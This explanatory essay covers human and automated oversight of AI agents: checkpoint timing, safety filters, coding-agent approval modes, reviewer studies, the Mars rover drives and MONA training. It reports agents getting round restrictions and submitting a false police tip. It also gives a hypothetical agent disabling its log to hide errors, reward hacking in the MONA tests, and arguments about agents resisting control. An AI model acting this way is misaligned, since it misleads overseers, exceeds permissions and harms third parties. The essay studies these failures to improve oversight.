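The agent's speed matters more. An agent that works five times as fast makes faults five times as often, and each fault does damage five times as fast. The best interval between reviews for a perfect reviewer therefore drops from 4.5 hours to 54 minutes. The manager would then spend half an hour of every 54 minutes reviewing, which few managers could keep up.

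Quick automatic checks can take over some of this work. At the original speed, a check that takes 0.01 hours and catches half of all faults should run every 22 minutes. The total loss is then about 0.05 hours per hour of work, a quarter of the loss with the perfect manager. But the formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the fault. Repeating a row count won't reveal swapped dates, so the manager's review is most valuable if it covers what the automatic checks can't detect.

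The formula also treats q as fixed. If people pay less attention as reviews become more frequent, some of the benefit of a shorter interval disappears.

### Checks that have to come first

The formula fails for irreversible harm because it assumes that catching a fault stops the damage. If an agent deletes data that would take 200 hours to reconstruct, a review ten minutes later may well catch the mistake, but the company still has to spend 200 hours reconstructing the data. Reviewing more often helps only if a review happens to fall before the deletion.

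A check before the step has a different calculation. Let p be the chance that the step is a mistake, and D the resulting loss. The check is worthwhile if

$$q\,p\,D > c.$$

Suppose an uncaught mistake loses 200 hours of work (D), and a review takes half an hour and catches half of all mistakes. The review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake (p) is above 0.5%. This calculation doesn't use the time since the last review.

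A scheduled review can also catch the mistake in advance, as long as the look-ahead is longer than the time between reviews. But facts can change after the manager approves. Suppose all records match on Thursday afternoon, but 300 new orders arrive overnight and are stored only in the old database. Friday's deletion would then destroy orders that didn't exist when the manager approved it. The software should therefore check the approved conditions immediately before the deletion.

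### A segment has to end somewhere safe

A checkpoint is of little use if stopping there causes harm. Suppose the agent is converting the customer table in place, and its approved segment ends at five o'clock with half the rows converted. Every command was correct, but the old applications can't read the converted rows and the new ones can't read the rest, so customers can't place orders until someone approves the next segment. If the agent had converted a copy, it could have stopped at any point without interrupting orders.

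Control theorists call the missing property recursive feasibility. A planner has it if carrying out the committed part of a valid plan always leaves it with a valid plan at the next planning time. A common way to ensure this is a terminal condition, like those in the stability proofs. Every plan must end in a safe set, a set of states where the system can stay indefinitely without breaking any limit. If the model is accurate, the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe set, even if the planner finds nothing better.

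The old plan thus serves as a backup. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used this idea to build a predictive safety filter, which sits between a learning algorithm and the machine it controls:

1. The learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan of N steps that starts with this action, or with the closest possible one, respects every limit, and ends in the safe set.
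3. If such a plan exists, the machine carries out its first action.
4. If none exists, the filter searches again with a shorter plan. With an accurate model this always succeeds, because the rest of the last plan is one solution.
5. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the machine ends up in the safe set, where a simple controller keeps it safe.

The filter works without information about the learning algorithm's objective. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that keeping a system safe is generally a simpler problem than controlling it well. They also note that the same filter could override a student driver's actions.

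To allow for model error, the filter applies tighter limits to planned states that are further ahead. With the settings in the pendulum test, the limits are 2% tighter one step ahead and about 38% tighter at step 20. The filter also avoids plans that pass through regions where its model is too uncertain. If the remaining error is small enough, the system has at least a chosen probability of staying within its limits at all times.

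In the simulated test, an algorithm had to learn to swing a pendulum from hanging down to pointing up, without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The safe set was slow movement near the bottom. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts and never broke a limit, whereas the same learning policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less as its model improved.

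*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) put such a filter on physical miniature race cars, driven by people or by a network trained to imitate driving. A filter can permit more aggressive driving if it plans further ahead or has a larger safe set. Limited computing power restricted how far ahead the filter could plan, so the researchers enlarged the safe set. A software designer could similarly add more points where the agent can stop, instead of making it plan far enough ahead to reach the next one.

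### Tests on the road

A car in traffic can't stop by refusing to act, because it keeps moving if nobody brakes. Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore presents a planner that always has an emergency manoeuvre ready to stop the car safely.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff use a similar backup to check plans from any source. The car's ordinary plan is comfortable and assumes other road users will do the most likely thing. The verifier calculates everywhere they could legally go. It then finds the last moment in the plan at which the car can still avoid them all (the time-to-react) and attaches an emergency manoeuvre that starts then.

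The car may follow a new plan only if the verifier can confirm both parts. Otherwise the car continues with the last verified plan, including its emergency ending. The car starts at a standstill, so it has a safe option from the beginning, and each verified plan provides one for the next planning round.

In 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, some with simulated road users, the car stayed safe every time. In one experiment, Pek and Althoff gave it a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, swerved and didn't react to a foam dummy car in its lane. The verifier let the car follow this plan for seven seconds, then stopped it in front of the dummy. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports a similar result for recorded city traffic, where the car executed only safe plans even when its planner didn't account for other road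 users.

A verifier could keep the car safe by stopping it constantly, so the rate of interventions matters too. Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich and ran the verifier on the recordings. On the trip with the most interventions, it would have stepped in at 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. They examined all 101 and judged 47 to be justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The verifier's model didn't include right-of-way rules, which caused 33 of the other 54.

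The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. For an office agent, each false alarm might take half an hour of someone's time. If the agent stopped for a person at the same rate as the car's interventions, it would stop about 16 times in every 1,000 checks, and about half of those stops would be unnecessary.

### Copies, rollback and a place to wait

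The time-to-react also determines when an agent has to ask for help, though a person takes far longer to respond than a brake does. Suppose that after the switch to the new database, the company can return to the old one by replaying a log of the last three days' changes. On the fourth day the oldest entries expire and the company can no longer switch back, even if nobody has done anything. If the manager may take a day to answer, the agent has to ask by the end of the second day.

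Until then, the simplest backup is for the agent to run its next segment on a staging copy and change the live system only after the harness has checked the result. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the 2026 documentation for its coding agent Codex, similarly recommends working on a separate branch (a parallel version of the code) and making frequent commits (saved versions) so that users can undo the work in small pieces. The cloud version of Codex runs in isolated containers that prevent access to the user's machine.

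Once a change goes live, safety depends on being able to undo it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a snapshot of the user's files, called a checkpoint, at every prompt. The user can rewind to a checkpoint, but according to Anthropic, this doesn't undo changes the agent made through shell commands, most edits by its helper agents, or most changes made outside the session. Claude Code keeps only the 100 most recent checkpoints, and by default it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the last one.

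A database agent usually works through commands, which the rewind function doesn't cover, so a manager who relied on it would be unable to undo most of the job. The company should test the rollback before relying on it, by restoring the old system on a spare machine and comparing the records. It should repeat the test during the job, because a backup that worked on Monday may lack everything customers have entered since.

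The agent also needs a safe state to wait in when no reviewer answers, because stopping halfway through a migration isn't safe. For the database agent, this could be a state where both systems are running and in sync, no job is half done, the disk has room for several more days of data, and no scheduled task will delete anything. If no one answers, the harness should treat the irreversible step as refused. Waiting takes some storage and time, but the agent can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

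### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A software agent rarely has a verified model of its surroundings. The driving verifier relies on the physics of braking and on traffic law to limit what can happen in the next few seconds, but nobody can list everything that colleagues, customers and other programs might do to a database over two weeks.

Even for a car, it is hard to compute exactly which states are safe. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), the researchers couldn't do this for their test vehicle, so they trained a large neural network to stand in for the exact safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small departures from the model's assumptions can make a safety filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system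 back to where the filter works. An office agent might have no such route back. For example, if it sends 4,000 invoices with the wrong dates, restoring the database doesn't recall them.

A company can partly make up for the missing model by restricting what the agent can do. If the agent's account can't reach the live database, the harness doesn't have to predict what its commands would do there. The agent can work freely within these limits, and the checks can concentrate on its requests to exceed them.

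### Where current products stop

Both Claude Code and Codex now combine restrictions like these with approvals. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in which Claude reads files, explores and writes a plan, while the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes, or approve it. When approving it, the user chooses whether to review each of Claude's edits.

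After the user approves a plan in plan mode, Claude starts on the work, and the user has to switch back to plan mode to review another plan. This is closer to approving a plan for the whole task once than to approving one stage at a time. The user could ask for a plan that covers only the next stage, but would have to repeat the request after every stage.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network access. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual mode with auto mode as the default on many plans. In auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. The actions it blocks by default include production deployments and migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks certain forced deletions whose target is a variable it can't resolve, until the user or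 Claude supplies the exact location. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change partly by how users respond when Claude asks for approval. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This might mean that people examine plans more carefully, though a plan also offers more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include the database move.

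By default, Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. The agent can change files in its workspace but can't use the network, and it has to ask before going beyond these limits. Calls to outside tools always need approval if the tool labels them as destructive, so this safeguard depends on accurate labels.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional second agent that can answer most of these requests in place of the user. If it refuses one, the main agent must find a safer approach or ask the user, and may not look for a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the main agent's current turn. If the review times out, the action doesn't run.

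*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and for the other 720 the agent asked to leave it. The reviewer approved 713 of those requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. At half a minute per request, a person would need six hours to answer all 720 and 90 seconds to answer three.

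The reviewer isn't reliable enough to be the only protection for an irreversible step. In artificial tests of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations, it refused 90.3% of the actions it should have. It also doesn't check work inside the sandbox. If the agent wrote the wrong dates into its own working copy, nothing would trigger a review until the agent tried to move the data out, and that request might look routine.

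Both products stop the agent mainly at particular actions and boundaries. Neither product's documentation describes reviews at regular time intervals, or reviews triggered when results differ from the agent's predictions. A company that wanted either would have to build it into its own harness.

The products don't necessarily make the agent wait when nobody is available. If Claude Code runs without a way to ask the user and reaches the limit on blocked actions, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This protects the old database from a blocked deletion but doesn't ensure that the two systems are in sync while everyone is away.

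Users can also set a checkpoint in words, such as "wait until I review before deploying". Claude Code's classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. However, the classifier reads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the checkpoint can be lost on a long job, when the software may shorten the conversation and remove the message.

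Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks an action in every mode, for anyone who needs a firm guarantee. But a rule that matches the text of a command might miss a deletion inside a script the agent has written. It would be safer to give the agent an account that can't delete the old database, and to have the manager grant permission to delete it only after the final check.

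## Do human reviewers catch bad plans?

Human reviewers miss most bad plans that look plausible, and asking them to approve more things can make them miss more. The few encouraging results come from cases where the reviewer knew something the agent didn't.

### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most direct test. In it, 248 people did six everyday tasks with a language model agent, which wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into one action in a simulated environment. Three of the six plans had flaws. One group let the agent plan and act by itself, one could edit the plan, one could correct the actions, and one could do both. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

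| Task | Plan | Judged the plan correctly | Success without involvement | Success with involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

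The third column covers the two groups that couldn't edit plans, so everyone in it judged the same plans. On average, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their distrust didn't indicate whether a plan was flawed.

The currency task is the clearest failure. It needed two transactions, and the plan put both into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, and people who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two. Without editing, the agent missed a transaction every time, yet at least 80% of participants trusted the plan. (The credit card result is less damning. The researchers counted trust in that plan as a mistake, but the agent usually got the right result anyway.)

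Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan on average but made all three good plans worse. When people could edit the alarm plan but not the actions, the task succeeded 75% of the time instead of 95%. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but given these results, the plans they reject may not be the bad ones.

Correcting the agent's actions helped more consistently than editing its plans. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct actions raised success from 6% to 23%, which is still low. Across all six tasks, no group did significantly better than the others. Taking part also required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence, without making their trust more accurate.

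The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, and the participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A manager would know more about the company's database and care more about what happens to it. But a two-week migration is also much harder to check than a currency exchange. Better models make fewer planning mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

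### A reviewer who knows more

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent write the plan together. The agent proposes steps in ordinary language, the user can edit them or ask for changes, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. It also asks for approval before actions that its developers or a language model have flagged as hard to reverse.

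The first test used simulated users, played by language models, on 162 questions that can require web searches, code and files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user that had background information, including a plan written by a human. With a simulated user that lacked this information but used a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly.

These results show how much a knowledgeable partner can add, but only part of the gain comes from reviewing plans. The simulated user with background information also answered the agent's requests for help, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. It could also compare the agent's plan with a human-written one, which a manager usually won't have.

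Twelve real people then used the system for an hour, running three tasks at once. They often edited plans, mostly to add their own preferences, and many liked being able to. They were less reliable at checking the results. One participant realised that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was good enough. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

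Reviewers can notice a fault in a plan without correcting it. That is reasonable for dinner recipes, but the manager of a database migration might also let a small mismatch in the row counts go, especially at the end of the work week.

Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Some also found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change. Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing plans may take too much effort as the plans get longer. In three of their four sets of test tasks, the median plan had only two steps.

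### Approving by habit

Two problems can make a reviewer approve something harmful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes instead of checking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Fatigue can't explain much of what happened in the currency task, because each participant saw only six plans. Both problems probably matter in everyday use of coding agents, where a session can include dozens of requests.

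Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude Code tested whether people reviewing permission requests would refuse a dangerous one. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

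Suppose the database agent asks its manager to approve ten commands, one of which would destroy data. If the manager does as well as the testers did early on, the chance of catching it is 17%. If the agent asks about a hundred commands and the dangerous one comes late, the chance is 5%. The extra ninety requests therefore reduce the chance of catching the dangerous command by about 70%. They also encourage the manager to approve commands without reading them, since that gives the right answer throughout a long series of harmless commands. If attention falls like this, the earlier formula for the review interval recommends too many reviews.

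Sending reviewers fewer requests helps, but even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

The study also compared the testers with Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 it let through. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to catch the commands it missed as the ones it blocked. Adding a human who looked at the same text for the same kind of danger therefore raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

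Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake because the code wasn't theirs. But the way people use the product supports the same conclusion. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

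Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News. After 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from about 5% to 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, adds that the default at the time was to approve each action by hand, so some of the change may just be users changing the settings to suit them.

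Experienced users may interrupt more because they have turned approvals off, rather than because they are more alert. Without approvals, they can't stop the agent by refusing an action and can only interrupt it. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Even an alert user would rarely be quick enough to interrupt a deletion that takes one second.

A company could test its own reviewers with the vendor's method. The harness would occasionally show the manager a request that ought to be refused, and block it even if the manager approved it. If the manager approves 17 of 20 such requests, the company knows not to rely on that checkpoint.

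### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers have long reviewed each other's work before it goes live, so code review shows what happens when AI increases the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

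The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Much of the extra work went to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

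The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. The amount of careful attention reviewers could give seems to have stayed roughly fixed as the amount of code grew.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as the researchers say, but it doesn't prove that less human review did no harm, because several explanations fit. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The AI-written code may have had fewer serious faults. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case less human review would make little difference. Or some faults may still be in the code, because developers can only revert a change after somebody notices a problem.

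The swapped dates in the customer database would be a fault of this last kind. Nobody would undo the conversion until a customer complained. Reverts also miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain, as He, Agarwal and colleagues point out. To find out how good the reviews were, someone would have to plant known faults or closely examine a sample of approved changes.

Reviewers at this company were short of time, but they were no more lenient with AI-written code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

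*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, though this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, however, the share fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their working habits explain some of the difference but not the fall.

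### Two drives on Mars

Mars rover planners have worked in reviewed segments for decades because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, which is too long for anyone to steer it in real time. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers study the terrain and the rover's condition, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the plan and see the result only after the rover has carried it out. Between waypoints, the rover can steer around obstacles by itself.

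Rover planning is close to the proposal for AI agents. Each detailed plan covers one drive, a human checks it before the rover carries it out, and new observations arrive before the next drive. In December 2025 an AI model, Claude, wrote the detailed plans for the first time. It used orbital images and slope data to plan drives of 210 and 246 metres. It built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work.

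Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made only minor changes. In one place, ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed them more clearly the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route there more finely. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit in 2009.

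The engineers had several advantages over the participants in the currency task. They were experts with a good simulator and evidence the agent lacked, so they could find a problem that wasn't visible in the plan. The drives were also short, and the terrain was unlikely to change while they worked. They estimated that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route, so they expected to save time even with these checks.

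Two successful drives can't show how often this kind of review would catch a bad route, since the routes may have contained no serious mistakes. They do suggest giving the database agent's manager both the plan and evidence from outside it, such as the original invoices.

The comparison fails because waiting for human review holds back an office agent much more than a rover. JPL can spend hours of expert work on a drive of a few hundred metres because the rover can't do much without it. An office agent can run thousands of commands in the time it takes someone to review a plan carefully, and whoever pays for the agent will want it to keep working.

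### Harm in a single action

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

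On July 18, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges in its report that they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

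The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News), 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the delay unacceptable. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and it had never reached them. A spam filter seems to have prevented the harm by luck rather than through oversight.

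Nobody reviewed plans in this test, so it doesn't show that plan review failed, but it does show why it would have been difficult. A coarse plan would have been something like "open the page, think of a typical task, carry it out", and most people would have approved it. The harm was in one action that such a plan wouldn't have mentioned. A reviewer reading the log could have found the false tip that evening instead of months later, but only after Claude had sent it.

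Most of the behaviour in the report was what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is especially hard to catch in advance, because the obstacle often appears after the reviewer has approved the plan. Suppose the database agent's account can't read one of the order tables. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old script, uses it, and finishes copying the order history on time. The plan still has the stages the manager approved and its record of changes is empty, so neither shows that the agent used the password.

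Agents also make smaller errors when carrying out a plan. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, He, Demartini and Gadiraju examined 717 cases in which the plan was as good as it could be, and about a third still produced the wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. Most of the others came from actions the system couldn't carry out. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more within a step than its description suggested.

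A manager who approves a coarse plan can be expected to notice a wrong goal, a missing stage or an irreversible step that the plan names. The actions inside each stage need restrictions like those described earlier. An account that can't read other people's passwords would have stopped the workaround, and a rule against submitting forms on outside websites would have stopped the false tip. Neither restriction depends on a person paying attention at the right moment, but someone has to think of it beforehand, and Anthropic's list of forbidden actions shows how easy it is to leave one out. The manager also has to assume that the agent means to follow the written plan, because even a perfect reviewer couldn't confirm that by reading the plan.

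## Does a short commitment limit what the agent pursues?

A short commitment limits what an agent can do before the next check, but it doesn't change the agent's aims. An agent that carries out one day's work at a time can still choose each day's work to serve a goal two weeks away.

### Three separate limits

A designer can limit how far ahead the agent commits to a plan, how far ahead it looks, and which future outcomes its training rewards. The first two limits are settings of the agent's planning, while the third applies during training. With a one-day limit on reward, the developer scores each day's work that evening, and what happens to the database afterwards doesn't change the score.

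Receding horizon planning itself limits only how far ahead the agent commits to act. It doesn't determine how the model that makes the plans was trained.

An agent with a short commitment and a short look-ahead may still have long-range aims, so these limits don't guarantee that it is harmless or unable to scheme.

### How a one-step planner can have long-range aims

Let $V^*(x)$ be the lowest possible cost of finishing the task from state x, however long that takes. Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates this number to the next action:

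$$V^*(x) = \min_u \big[\, c(x,u) + V^*(f(x,u)) \,\big].$$

The lowest total cost from a state, $V^*$, is the smallest sum, over the available actions, of the action's cost and the lowest total cost from the state it leads to. An agent that looks one step ahead and uses $V^*$ as its terminal condition minimizes this same sum, so it picks the same action as an agent that plans to the end, apart from ties.

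Suppose the database agent tries to minimise its own hours of work, and it has made some errors while copying. If it leaves its activity log on, the finance team will use it to find the errors on Friday, and the agent will have to spend 10 hours fixing them. If it spends an extra hour on Monday switching the log off, nobody will find them.

| Monday's choice | Hours on Monday | Hours for the rest of the job | Total |
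|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the log | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Switch the log off | 6 | 4 | 10 |

An agent that plans through to Friday switches the log off. An agent that plans only one day ahead, with no terminal condition, keeps it, because 5 hours is less than 6. But if the one-day agent has the figures 14 and 4 as its terminal costs, it also switches the log off, without predicting what happens on Friday and without any information about the finance team. The choice stays the same as long as each figure is off by less than 4.5 hours.

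Training can have a similar effect on a language model, even though nobody writes such figures into it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. If switching off logs tended to lead to higher scores, the model can learn to favour doing so without working out each time why it helps. A harness that releases one command at a time doesn't remove that preference.

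### Agents trained for the long term

The log example, in which the agent treats the finance team's check as ten hours of extra work, is a mild version of a concern that Cohen, Kolt and colleagues raised in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that an agent trained to maximise reward has an incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the chance, and that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive to deceive people and resist their control.

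They also expect testing to miss the problem in sufficiently capable agents. An agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to behave well during a test, because good behaviour gets it more freedom later. They propose that developers should not be allowed to build long-term planning agents above some level of capability, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

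A short commitment wouldn't exempt an agent from this rule. The database agent looks two weeks ahead and picks Monday's commands because they serve the whole project, so it plans for the long term even if it stops every evening. The argument is about agents above some level of capability, and nobody knows what that level is, so today's agents don't refute it by finishing week-long tasks without seizing control.

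One could reply that a model doesn't necessarily adopt the aims its training encourages. It might never discover that removing oversight increases its reward, or other parts of its training might give it a stronger tendency to be honest. This weakens the prediction that such agents will resist control, but it offers little reassurance, because a model could also acquire a harmful aim that its reward never encouraged.

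Another approach, proposed in *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025), is to base rules on what agents do autonomously. Such a rule could limit commitment length, which an inspector can check in the harness, whereas nobody can yet reliably inspect a model's aims. The rule would not change those aims, so it would depend on the checks between segments.

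A developer could also keep the useful part of long-term planning and change what the training rewards.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed such a training method at Google DeepMind and called it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Switching off the log is similar, because it gains the agent nothing on Monday and helps only if the agent also leaves its errors in place.

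Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at step i that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\big],$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later ones. MONA drops everything after the current step and adds an approval term:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. This approval therefore acts as the terminal condition for a one-step window, but it comes from the overseer's judgement, made without seeing what the action leads to.

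Farquhar and colleagues use Bellman's equation to prove that the one-step agent does as well as one that optimises over the whole task if the approval equals the true value of what follows under the best policy. But such approval would also include the reward from hacks. If the overseer somehow supplied the figures 14 and 4 in the log example, the agent would go back to switching the log off.

A scheme earns no credit in training if its benefit depends on a chain of events that the overseer hasn't foreseen and approved. This protects the overseer even from schemes they don't detect or suspect. Suppose the overseer doesn't know that the log threatens the agent's score, and expects 4 more hours of work whether the agent keeps the log or switches it off. Keeping the log then totals 9 hours and switching it off totals 10, so training favours keeping it.

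Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It does have an incentive to control its current reward, which includes the overseer's opinion, so it could still learn to make a bad step sound good.

### What happened in the tests

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Two of them used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, both methods used the same rewards for the same steps and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

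In the coding test, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but didn't check how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. (The researchers told the model to begin as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so this wasn't a typical coding agent.)

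In the loan test, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model still used nationality by conveying it through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers switched the nationality label.

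The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. An agent optimised over a single step did what the designers wanted, while agents optimised over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but at least one horizon still gave good results without hacking.

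The approval had to be independent to prevent the hack. In a variant of the loan test, each summary was scored by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision. The hack came back because the model learned to write summaries that steered the copy towards the profitable answer. For the database agent, this would rule out the shortcut of scoring Monday's work by simulating the rest of the migration and checking how it ends.

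### What MONA costs

MONA can rule out good unexpected strategies along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. A MONA agent can still surpass the people it learns from. If the approval reflects the value of continuing as an expert would, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. But it will almost always get less measured reward than an agent trained on outcomes. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

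The method also does not prevent hacks that fit in one step. The recommended step is the largest one that an overseer can evaluate accurately, provided that it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage. The database deletion is a single command, so reducing the step size cannot make it harmless.

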